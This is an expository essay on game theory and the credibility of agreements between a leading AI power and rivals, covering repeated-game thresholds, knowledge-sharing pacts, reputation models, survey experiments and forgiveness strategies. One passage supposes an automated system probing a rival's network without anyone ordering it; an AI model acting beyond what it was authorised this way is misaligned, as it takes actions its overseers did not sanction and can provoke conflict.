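The basic table shows how much such doubts matter. Suppose a side must choose between the grim trigger and always defecting, without knowing which its partner has chosen. When δ is 0.9, the grim trigger earns 16 more in total than always defecting if the partner has also chosen it, and 1 less if the partner always defects. It is therefore worth choosing if the chance that the partner will cooperate is at least 1 in 17. When δ is 0.63, that chance has to be about 42 per cent, and when δ is 0.5, the side has to be certain. A serious chance that the contest will soon end therefore makes cooperation harder well before it makes it impossible, because each side needs more confidence in the other.

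The first column is probably the best guide to a settlement over AI, since the parties would be playing this game for the first time. In that column, increasing the chance of another round from 10.5 to 89.5 per cent raises cooperation by only about 13 percentage points. But governments have experience with treaties and have advisers who know the theory, so they may learn faster than people in a laboratory. The subjects were also equally strong, and none could end the game by winning it.

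Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied a game between unequal players. Each player gets an income every round and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each contribution by a factor that measures that player's productivity, then divide the pot equally. With two players, one with a factor of 1.6 gets back only 0.80 of each unit it contributes, so keeping the money is tempting, though both do best if both contribute everything.

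Full cooperation between two players can last only if each could lose at least as much when the other stops contributing as it gains by keeping its own money. For each player, this means that δ × (the other's income) × (the other's factor) ≥ (its own income) × (2 − its own factor). Applying this condition to the five versions that Hauser and colleagues ran as an online experiment gives the thresholds below.

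| Version | Incomes | Productivity factors | δ needed for full cooperation | Pairs in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 42 |
| Unequal incomes | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 42 |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 40 |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 39 |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | impossible | 40 |

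The results fit this pattern at its two extremes. Pairs produced the largest surplus when the richer player was also the more productive one. Most richer players then contributed the same share of their income as their partners, even though this meant giving three times as much. When the richer player was the less productive one, cooperation quickly broke down, and the richer player often matched only the amount the poorer one gave. The condition explains this breakdown, because the richer player ends each round with 72.5 under full cooperation but can have 75 by keeping everything. It is in the same position as the dominant party that does as well without an agreement.

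Hauser and his co-authors also show that extreme inequality always prevents full cooperation. If both players have a factor of 1.6, full cooperation becomes impossible once one of them has more than 80 per cent of the income, because the other has too little to withhold. If the richer player has a factor of 1.9 and the poorer one 1.3, the limit is about 93 per cent.

An AI leader may well resemble the richer and more productive player, since its computing power and expertise can create more value for both sides than its rival's can. That would let a fairly unequal agreement last, provided the leader contributes mainly what it is good at producing. In AI, though, the greater danger may be that an agreement increases one side's share of the income, which the experiment did not allow.

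### Paying in discoveries instead of money

If a settlement leaves the weaker party further behind each year, the stronger party loses its reason to honour it. Stafford and Trager's preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a bargain meant to avoid this. The stronger party shares some of its discoveries, and in return the weaker party stops its own research towards the most powerful form of the technology.

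In the model, two states build up knowledge of basic AI. A state that funds research in a given period makes a discovery with some probability, and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough to transformative AI, which benefits the first state to reach it and harms the other from then on. Basic knowledge is also valuable: if only the leader has a discovery, it gets the whole benefit, and if both states have it, they share the benefit.

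Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap between the two states never changes. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends and both go back to racing wherever racing is worthwhile. Under the pact, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without doing research. Accidents are also less frequent because only one state is testing new designs.

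Whether the pact lasts depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If the gap is small, the laggard may refuse to give up its good chance of winning a race, while a leader that is far ahead may refuse to share because it has little to fear from one. When basic discoveries bring so little benefit that a distant laggard would give up anyway, a large gap prevents a race even without a pact. When they bring moderate benefits and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the pact lasts only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

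Stafford and Trager give an example with a discount factor of 0.95, a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period of research, and a 10 per cent chance that any discovery is the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard breaks the pact. If the leader is two ahead, both keep it, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader breaks it. When the loser's loss is reduced from 4 to 1, the pact fails whatever the gap, because the leader no longer fears losing the race enough to share anything. In this model, higher stakes can therefore make the stronger party more likely to keep its word, as long as it might still lose.

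The risk of accidents gives the leader a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on the laggard's chance of winning. If the laggard's research could do enough damage to both states, the leader gains by continuing to share, however far ahead it is. This is the main exception to the rule that dominance weakens commitments. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) uses a related model to suggest when such damage is most likely. A laggard that sees its rival's victory as a catastrophe, and is close enough to have a chance of winning if it cuts corners on safety, will take risks that it would avoid if it drew level. This gives the laggard some leverage over the leader, but using it would endanger both states.

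Paying the laggard not to do research often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays but shares nothing, the gap widens with every discovery. The leader has less and less reason to pay, and can eventually stop because the laggard is too far behind to start a race. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing shortly before that point. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying earlier still, and so on back to the first payment. The deal is most likely to unravel when discoveries come quickly, since both sides can then predict when the payments will end. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still retaliate. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work.

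They find that perfect inspection is not always necessary. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but an accident would reveal it. The laggard still keeps to the pact if the breakthrough is far off or accidents do serious damage, because secret research is expensive and the leader's discoveries are free. In another version, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader has to hand over a discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a leader that runs out of discoveries will appear to be cheating, and the pact may collapse even though nobody broke it.

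Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty that would only stop nuclear weapons from spreading. States without the weapons objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build them within a decade. The final text promised them civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But Stafford and Trager also cite one historian, Swango, who denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and several studies that found states were more likely to seek weapons if they had received civilian nuclear help. Alliances also gave many states a reason not to build their own weapons.

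A pact to share AI technology would require the leader to have something it can withhold. If rivals can copy its models or read about its methods within months, as Chinese companies have often done, they gain less from a promise to share and lose less when the sharing stops. Tighter controls on access would make the promise worth more, but they would also increase the leader's advantage before any agreement, perhaps so much that it would no longer sign.

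The pact in this model ends when the leader makes the final breakthrough. The leader keeps that discovery to itself, and neither state has another move. The laggard accepts this because years of free knowledge are worth more to it than a small chance of winning. The leader makes no promise about how it will use transformative AI, and by then the laggard could not enforce one by threatening to resume the race.

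## How far does reputation bind a party that could win without it?

Other states and companies may refuse to deal with a winner that breaks its word, even when the loser can no longer respond. In game theory, a party's reputation is what others believe about its type, or hidden disposition. An opportunist keeps promises only while it benefits from doing so, but outsiders have to judge it by its conduct, so it can gain by acting as a restrained leader would.

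### Why an opportunist keeps its word for a while

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied reputation for carrying out threats rather than keeping promises. A chain store has a monopoly in several towns, and in each town in turn a different competitor decides whether to enter. In one set of payoffs that fits their model, the competitor gets 0 and the monopolist gets 2 if the competitor stays out. If the competitor enters and the monopolist gives way, the competitor gets 0.5 and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist starts a price war instead, the competitor loses 0.5 and the monopolist loses 1. The monopolist would therefore fight only to deter later competitors. In the last town there are none, so it would give way there, and by the same reasoning the threat fails in each earlier town, as cooperation does when both sides know which round is last.

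Kreps and Wilson then let the competitors suspect, with a probability of one in ten, that this monopolist enjoys price wars and will always fight. A competitor stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In the last town, an ordinary monopolist would give way, so the suspicion must be above one-half to keep the competitor out. With two towns left, a suspicion just over one-quarter is enough, because an ordinary monopolist may also fight to look dangerous in the last town. The threshold halves with each additional town, to one-eighth with three left and one-sixteenth with four. One-tenth is above one-sixteenth but below one-eighth, so nobody enters while four or more towns remain.

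With three towns left, the competitor enters. An ordinary monopolist now fights with a probability of one-third, which brings the overall chance of a price war to 40 per cent. If it fights, the suspicion that it is not ordinary rises from 10 to 25 per cent. If it gives way, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and all the remaining competitors enter. When many towns remain, very little suspicion is enough to deter entry. A suspicion of one in a thousand keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

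Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the same problem in a companion article in the same journal issue. Kreps and Wilson credit them with a variant in which the threat can remain credible even though every competitor knows that the monopolist is ordinary, because none is sure that the others know.

The same reasoning applies to promises. In the MIT lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) notes that two players in a prisoner's dilemma of known length will cooperate until the last few rounds if each might be committed to returning cooperation for cooperation. Similarly, a stronger party might make a new promise each round to a partner who relies on it only if the chance that it will be kept is at least *q*. An opportunist gains by breaking the promise, but nobody trusts it afterwards. With *n* rounds left, the partner will rely on the promise if it thinks there is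 at least a *q*<sup>*n*</sup> chance that the stronger party is truly committed to keeping its promises.

| Rounds left | Belief needed if the partner requires 50% confidence | Belief needed if the partner requires 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 6% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 22 | almost none | 10% |

A partner that risks only money might accept the first standard. A rival that can tolerate no more than a 10 per cent risk of losing its sovereignty, as in the example from Patell and Guest, needs the second. If both think the leader has a one in ten chance of being restrained, the partner will rely on the leader's promises when at least four rounds remain, but the rival will do so only when at least 22 remain. Reputation therefore protects a partner's money much better than a rival's sovereignty.

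The leader must also care enough about later rounds. With the payoffs above, Kreps and Wilson show that an ordinary monopolist gives way to the first competitor if its discount factor is below one-third, because a price war would then cost more than it brought in, even if it kept every later competitor out for good.

### What a patient party can secure

Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium depends on the particular type that competitors fear. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a more general result. It concerns the course of action to which a party would most like to bind itself, such as always keeping its promises. If others give any positive probability to its being the type that always acts that way, a sufficiently patient party earns almost as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could bind itself. This result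 rules out the outcomes allowed by the folk theorem that are bad for the party with the reputation.

In Wolitzky's proof, whenever the party keeps its word although others thought it fairly likely to break it, their belief that it is the trustworthy type rises by at least a fixed proportion. A probability cannot rise above 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. If others start with a 10 per cent belief that the party is trustworthy, and cooperate only when they are at least 90 per cent confident that it will keep its word, they can hold back in at most 21 rounds. If they need only 50 per cent confidence, they can hold back in at most three. At worst, the party loses those rounds. The next table gives the share of the full value of being trusted that it is still sure to get, assuming it earns nothing in a round when others hold back.

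| Discount factor | Others need 50% confidence | Others need 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 11% |
| 0.63 | 25% | almost nothing |

The last row is the earlier example of a contest with a 30 per cent chance of ending in each round. A leader in that contest has little reason to spend 21 rounds winning over a frightened rival.

In this model, the party gains only from what others do once they trust it, so they must remain able to give it something it wants. They must also be able to observe its behavior while they still distrust it. Levine and Fudenberg say that the result needs changing when the two sides move in turn, because others may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. This makes a reputation for keeping promises harder to build than one for carrying out threats. A competitor that doubts the monopolist's threat enters the town and finds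 out whether it was real, whereas a state that doubts a leader's promise declines the deal, so the leader never gets the chance to keep it. A distrusted leader would first have to show restraint in some way that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation.

Another condition is that the party faces a succession of short-lived partners who each think only about the present round. A rival state is a single opponent that thinks ahead, and Wolitzky explains why the argument fails against such an opponent. The rival may suspect that the leader will keep its promises only until the rival disarms, and then attack. Kept promises are no evidence against this suspicion, since a leader with that plan would have kept them too. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* accordingly finds that the guaranteed payoff is generally lower against a long-lived opponent than against short-lived ones. One of the ways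 round the problem that Wolitzky describes is to assume that each side sees the other's conduct with some random error, so that the rival occasionally finds out how the leader would react to other moves. This also requires the leader to be much more patient than the rival.

Wolitzky reports a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that an opportunist's reputation eventually wears away when others see its conduct imperfectly. After a long good record, others put an isolated bad sign down to chance, so the opportunist can cheat now and then with little harm to its reputation. But enough of these lapses reveal that it is an opportunist. The result fits AI developers fairly well, because outsiders see only some of what happens inside them.

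A reputation can last if the party's type may change. In a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, which Wolitzky also covers, there is a small chance each round that a party of a randomly drawn type replaces the current one. Others never become certain of the party's type, so it always has a reason to maintain its reputation. Changes of government cause the type shift problem, but they may also help, because each new government that still needs others' trust has a reason to earn it.

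### When winning removes the need for partners

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) studies games that the players' actions can end permanently, as when a competitor drives a firm out of its market or a revolt overthrows a government. In such games, a reputation can be worthless even to a party that values the distant future as highly as the present and whose actions everyone sees exactly. The party may not survive long enough to benefit from its early sacrifices, so its effective discount factor is low however patient it is.

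Luo finds two conditions that together restore the benefit. The party must have a good enough chance of surviving to make the sacrifices worthwhile, and others must respond only to their belief about its type. Luo shows that if others can vary their behaviour for other reasons, the party does very badly in some equilibria despite its patience.

In Luo's model, a party that leaves the game gets nothing afterwards, but one that leaves by winning a contest over AI may get a great deal. Suppose a leader gets 1 a round while it honours its agreements. A breach gives it a chance of permanent dominance, worth 3 a round without any partners, but if the attempt fails, nobody deals with it again and it gets 0. Leaving aside any immediate gain, the breach is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one-third. The discount factor doesn't affect this threshold, because the leader is comparing one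 permanent income with another.

In Levine and Fudenberg's model, patience makes a party willing to give up a gain today to be trusted later. But if the party has a good chance of lasting dominance, patience also makes it value that dominance more, so patience is no longer a safeguard.

Patell and Guest apply their power shift problem, in which the gains from a breach outgrow the penalty, to America's reputation. They think losing that reputation would do America some harm, since a country that could simply outgrow its rivals might prefer that to ruling a hostile world. But they think the harm is probably too small to make a promise credible without other support. The amount of harm depends on what the winner would still need from others. For instance, a leader that relied on foreign chip factories would have partners to lose even after it had overtaken every rival in AI.

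### Do governments have reputations?

The models assume that others remember a party's conduct and use it to judge new cases. Some of the best evidence for this assumption comes from lending. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, studied three centuries of government borrowing and found that lenders charged untested borrowers more, then lowered their rates as the borrowers built a record of repayment. Lending suits the theory because a government that wants another loan has to return to lenders who can refuse.

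Scholars disagree more about how much reputation matters in war and peace. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) sides with those who think a state's past conduct affects its credibility. It draws on Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who argued in 2015 that a state's record shows how much it cares about an issue and how willing it is to fight. It also discusses the opposing view of Mercer, who holds that observers often attribute a state's good behaviour to its circumstances and so don't trust it more the next time. It counts Press among the scholars who explain credibility by relative power. If Press is right about promises as well as threats, rivals will judge a dominant state by what it could now gain from breaking a promise and pay little attention to its record.

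Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has separate reputations in separate fields, so a government known for paying its debts may have a poor reputation for keeping arms treaties. If they are right, an AI leader that pays a rival its share of the profits on time gives little evidence that it will respect the rival's sovereignty. It would also risk less by breaking a promise to respect that sovereignty, because its reputation as a trading partner might survive.

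Reputations may belong to leaders as well as to states, and they fade. Cebul and colleagues give Bismarck as an example of a leader who built one deliberately. After defeating Austria and France, he took no territory from Austria and bound Germany with a series of treaties, which helped prevent an alliance between France and Russia for several decades. His successors undid this work. A promise can also outlast a state's interest in keeping it, as in the case of Libya. Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. The United States intervened against his government in 2011, arguably in breach of those assurances. Neither case is a clean test, because much else changed in the meantime.

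Strong states often fail to get their way by threats. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) puts their success rate at only about a third and attributes many of the failures to the target's fear that it will be punished even if it complies. Cebul and colleagues suggest that this fear led Mao to discount American promises of restraint in 1950, after American forces had crossed the 38th parallel in Korea. The more able a state is to carry out a threat, the less reason the target has to believe that giving in will make it safe.

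Cebul and colleagues explain that a good record can answer this fear in two ways. It may show that the state's aims are limited, which helps if the problem is private information. It may also be an asset that the state doesn't want to lose, which can help with a commitment problem. Only the second gives an aggressive government a reason to keep its word, and dominance may reduce the value of that asset.

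### Testing belief in a powerful state's promises

Cebul and colleagues tested the effects of both power and reputation in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. The respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands. China threatened to act against American forces in the region if the United States refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Half the respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and the other half that the United States was. They also read that China had divided another island chain with Vietnam in 2020. Some were told that China had since kept to that deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

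Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave in. Chinese superiority lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18 points, while a record of keeping the deal raised it by 0.34. Superiority raised belief in China's threat by 0.40 points, and a good record had no clear effect on that belief. China could therefore appear restrained without appearing weak. Respondents who read about the good record were about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand.

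A good record more than offset the distrust that power caused, which is encouraging for a stronger party. But its effect was modest, since differences in China's record explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in the answers. The experiment also tested only regional superiority over a country that could still hit back, so it does not show that the result would hold for a state that no longer had to fear anyone.

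*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) points to another weakness. In the scenario where China had broken its word, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than to the broken promise. Takei kept the aggression constant in a survey of 1,515 Americans in May 2024. All of them read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s, and some also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

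| Effect of learning about the earlier commitment | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in future commitments, four-point scale | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Share who thought they would believe future commitments | −18 points | −5 points (not statistically significant) |

Breaking a promise therefore did damage of its own to a country's reputation, and the damage was greater for a rival than for an ally. This weakens the case for relying on third countries to restrain a leader, because the countries whose trade and support the leader needs most are likely to be its allies, and allies may be the most forgiving.

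For each of two countries, Takei also asked whether respondents supported its change of policy, wanted to work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and neither country showed one in willingness to work with its government. In the reputation models, distrust restrains a party because others stop cooperating with it. Takei's respondents distrusted the next promise from a country that had broken one, but they were still willing to work with that country on shared concerns.

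### Would voters punish a profitable breach?

Audience costs are the penalties a leader faces, at home or abroad, for visibly breaking a public promise. Voters might punish a leader because the breach harms the country's reputation or because it makes the leader look incompetent. If the leader expects this, promising publicly helps make the promise believable.

Most research on audience costs concerns leaders who threaten to fight and then back down. Fewer studies examine leaders who promise peace and then break the promise, and Takei's summary of them shows that their results conflict. Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved more of a president who had promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it. Quek also found that citizens punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated Levy and colleagues' study in 2023, they did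 not find the effect.

Even the positive results are little help in predicting how voters would react to a breach that benefits their country. Entering a war after promising to stay out exposes a country to losses, whereas breaking an AI agreement might save its taxpayers large payments to a foreign rival or remove that rival as a threat. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit, and the evidence gives little reason to disagree. A promise to an adversary is probably safer if a domestic group, such as companies that sell to the other side, would lose money when the government broke it, because that group would object whether or not voters cared about honesty.

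Democracies may have no special advantage in making binding public commitments. A survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, found that people in a threatened country recognise that a foreign leader would face a backlash at home for backing down. They expected about the same backlash for a dictator as for an elected leader. If promises work like threats in this respect, which the experiment didn't test, an American president and a Chinese leader could bind themselves through public promises to about the same degree.

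### Pledges by AI developers

Developers have made many of their safety pledges to the public at large, so nobody can sue if they withdraw them. In February 2026, Anthropic openly removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

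Revising a pledge openly is different from breaking it. An announced change gives customers, staff and governments time to respond, while a company that leaves a pledge on its website and secretly ignores it deceives everyone who relies on it. Announcing the change is also weak evidence against the opportunism Kreps and Wilson describe, since a pure opportunist would keep the good reputation the pledge brought until honoring the pledge required a sacrifice.

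For a party that relied on the original pledge, though, the difference may be small. A promise to pause matters most when competitors are close, because that is when the promiser has the most to lose by pausing. If the promiser can withdraw the pledge because competitors are close, a rival that slowed down in return would get a warning but no pause. A pledge with an explicit exception for close competition is more honest than an absolute one that nobody expects to survive, but it offers a rival less. Rivals should therefore consider who can change a pledge and how much notice they would get, as well as what it says.

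The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also rests on reputation, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The auditor could make the accord stronger than a bare promise, because the reputation models work only if others can see what a party does. But the auditor would have to report breaches outside the company, including to customers, investors or officials whose cooperation the company needs.

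## When does generosity keep an agreement alive?

Two sides that both mean to keep an agreement can still appear to break it. After a contest over AI, one side's automated system might probe the other's network without anyone ordering it to, or an inspector might mistake repairs to a data centre for an expansion. If the side that sees an apparent breach uses the grim trigger, the agreement ends there. With one such event per side in every hundred rounds, an agreement would last about 50 rounds on average.

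Tit-for-tat is a milder rule that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that the rule is appealing because it is never the first to defect and the best reply to it is to cooperate.

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes, though. Suppose A and B both use it and A defects once by accident. B copies that defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, each averaging 2.5 a round in the basic table, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both sides defecting. In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each cell of the table, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, instead of 3. Rarer mistakes make each phase longer but leave the average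 the same. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits this result to Molander, who showed in 1985 that any amount of error eventually reduces two tit-for-tat players to the payoff of two players choosing at random.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat returns cooperation for cooperation but forgives a fixed share of defections, chosen at random. A larger share, *q*, helps the two sides recover sooner from a mistake, but it also makes cheating more profitable. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how large *q* can safely be. Write *S* for the payoff from cooperating while the other side defects, which is 0 in the basic table. The limit, which the lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* derive and the software library egttools also uses, is

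*q* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

The first expression concerns a side that cheats once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains *T* − *R*, or 2, immediately. With probability 1 − *q*, the other side retaliates in the next round, and the cheat gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating gains nothing overall if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be no more than one-third. The second expression concerns a side that always defects. It gets 5 when the other side forgives it and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*q*. When *q* is one-half, that average reaches 3, the same as the payoff from cooperating. The lower of the two limits applies, so the largest safe value of *q* is one-third, at which a constant defector averages only 2.33.

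At that rate, a mistake has a two-thirds chance of provoking a retaliation, which has the same chance of provoking another, so each mistake leads to two retaliations on average. Each mistake or retaliation lowers the two sides' combined score by one point. If each side makes one mistake in a hundred rounds, each averages about 2.97 points per round.

The formula gives the next round the same weight as the present one. If the next round is discounted by a factor δ, the limit in the basic table becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 26 per cent when δ is 0.9 and zero when δ is 0.67. Expecting the contest to end soon lowers δ, which leaves a party little or no room to forgive. In the earlier example, where the contest has a 30 per cent chance of ending each round, the effective δ is 0.63, and even strict tit-for-tat is too mild to deter a single breach.

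Grim repeated Nowak and Sigmund's simulation, in which strategies compete and the more successful ones spread. It began with 121 strategies, all of which sometimes made errors. Those close to constant defection did well at first. It took a near-copy of tit-for-tat to drive them out, and they were almost gone by the 250th generation. More forgiving strategies then replaced the near-copy one after another, with forgiveness rates of 10, 20 and finally 30 per cent, the closest available rate to one-third.

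When Grim placed the players on a grid, where each dealt only with its neighbours and copied the most successful of them, the best forgiveness rate rose to two-thirds. Under the basic payoff table, a constant defector would earn 3.67 a round from such a forgiving partner. Generous players survive on a grid because they mostly meet one another, which two rival states can't arrange. In *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), the most successful strategy defects once after a breach and then tries to restore cooperation. It did well when mistakes were common, but others could exploit it if cooperation brought too little benefit or if exploiters already dominated the population.

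### Other ways to recover from a mistake

Under contrite tit-for-tat, a side that has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and cooperation then resumes. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps its last move if that move earned a good payoff (3 or 5) and changes it otherwise. After a mistake, both sides defect for one round and then return to cooperation. The table compares the strategies in the basic game when both sides use the same one.

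| Strategy | After one mistaken defection | Combined loss of the two sides | What a constant defector earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting until the next mistake | 1 a round until then | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one-third | Two retaliations on average | 3 on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 2 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 5 | 3 |

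Contrite tit-for-tat has the best results, but it works only when the offender knows it has offended. It suits the case of the automated system that probed a network, because the system's owner can check the logs and accept a penalty. It fails when an inspector mistakes repairs for an expansion, because the accused side knows it did nothing wrong, treats the retaliation as a new breach and retaliates in turn. Generous tit-for-tat recovers from both kinds of error because it doesn't require the two sides to agree on who broke the agreement first.

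*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reported that this strategy did unexpectedly well in longer simulations, but it is a poor choice for a weaker party. Against a constant defector it cooperates every other round, so it averages 0.5 points per round while the defector averages 3, as much as the defector would get from mutual cooperation. A stronger party that used it would also alarm its partners, because once it has defected successfully against a side that doesn't retaliate, it keeps defecting.

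In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that fix a relationship between the two sides' payoffs whatever the other side does. A stronger party can use them for extortion. To make its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 three times the weaker party's, it can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the other side alone has defected, 7/26 after it alone has defected, and never after mutual defection. If the weaker party always cooperates, the stronger party cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and earns 3.73 a round, while the weaker party earns 1.91. The weaker party could defect in protest, but that would lower its own payoff.

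The lecture notes compare extortion to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Extortion works on a weaker party that takes whatever is best for it at the moment, but one that thinks ahead may refuse until the terms improve. Two extortioners facing each other each end up with a payoff of 1.

Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin later studied generous versions. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) defines these as strategies that are never the first to defect and that leave the player further below the mutual-cooperation payoff than its partner. For example, if the player's shortfall is twice its partner's, a partner that always defects can end up with 1.89 a round and the player with 0.78. The partner is still 1.11 a round worse off than under mutual cooperation, which discourages defection,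 but the player is 2.22 worse off.

Only a stronger party can comfortably bear those losses. It is also better suited to contrite tit-for-tat, because it can usually accept one retaliation without danger, and doing so shows that the agreement limits it too. A weaker party is safer using ordinary generous tit-for-tat with a low rate of forgiveness. Neither party should apply any of these rules to an attack that would leave it unable to respond.

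### Forgiveness and better terms

A party loses something by forgiving only when the other side commits a breach. A stronger party that offers better terms than its power requires gives something up in every round, but its offer also changes how much each side can safely forgive. In the unequal game used earlier, the stronger party gets 6 by defecting alone and 2 from mutual defection, while the weaker gets 4 and 1. If either party gets 0 when it alone cooperates, Nowak and Sigmund's formula gives these limits on forgiveness.

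| Split when both cooperate (stronger to weaker) | Share of the weaker party's breaches that the stronger can forgive | Share of the stronger party's breaches that the weaker can forgive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3 | 67% | none |
| 3.71 to 2.29 | 25% | 38% |
| 4 to 2 | none | 50% |

Under an equal split, the weaker party has so much to lose that the stronger can overlook most of the weaker's apparent breaches. But the stronger party is also more tempted to cheat, so the weaker has to answer every breach. On 4 to 2 terms, the stronger party has to be strict and the weaker can be lenient. Only the split in the middle row, which is also the most durable given δ, lets both sides forgive some mistakes.

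Dominance reduces this room for error. If the stronger party could get 4 from mutual defection, the best split would be 4.4 to 1.6, and the weaker party could forgive at most a fifth of breaches, while the stronger could forgive none. An agreement then depends on both sides making very few mistakes, or on inspectors who can quickly tell an accident from a breach.

### What people do when mistakes are common

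Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people respond to errors. At Harvard, 384 volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. In most sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. It told players when it had reversed their own move but not their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate or accidental.

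A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in every session except those with a benefit of 3. The table covers the last four games of each session. A "lenient" player kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and a "forgiving" player returned to cooperation after punishing a defection.

| Benefit divided by cost | Moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
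|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | none | 78% | 42% | 19% |

People were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, and many told the experimenters that this was why they let the first one pass. Leniency was also far more common when cooperation was valuable enough to be worth saving. Most cooperative players waited for two or three defections before responding, which neither tit-for-tat nor its generous version does. The analysis found nobody using win-stay, lose-shift.

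Leniency could also earn more points than strict retaliation. With the largest benefit and one move in eight reversed, punishing only after two defections in a row would have earned an estimated 29.7 points a game against the strategies people were using, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for the grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. But with the smallest benefit, constant defection earned the most. Fudenberg and colleagues also compared players' choices with how much money they later gave away in a separate task, and concluded that people were lenient more out of strategy than kindness. FORRT's online record of replications lists one repeat of the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* experiment, which succeeded.

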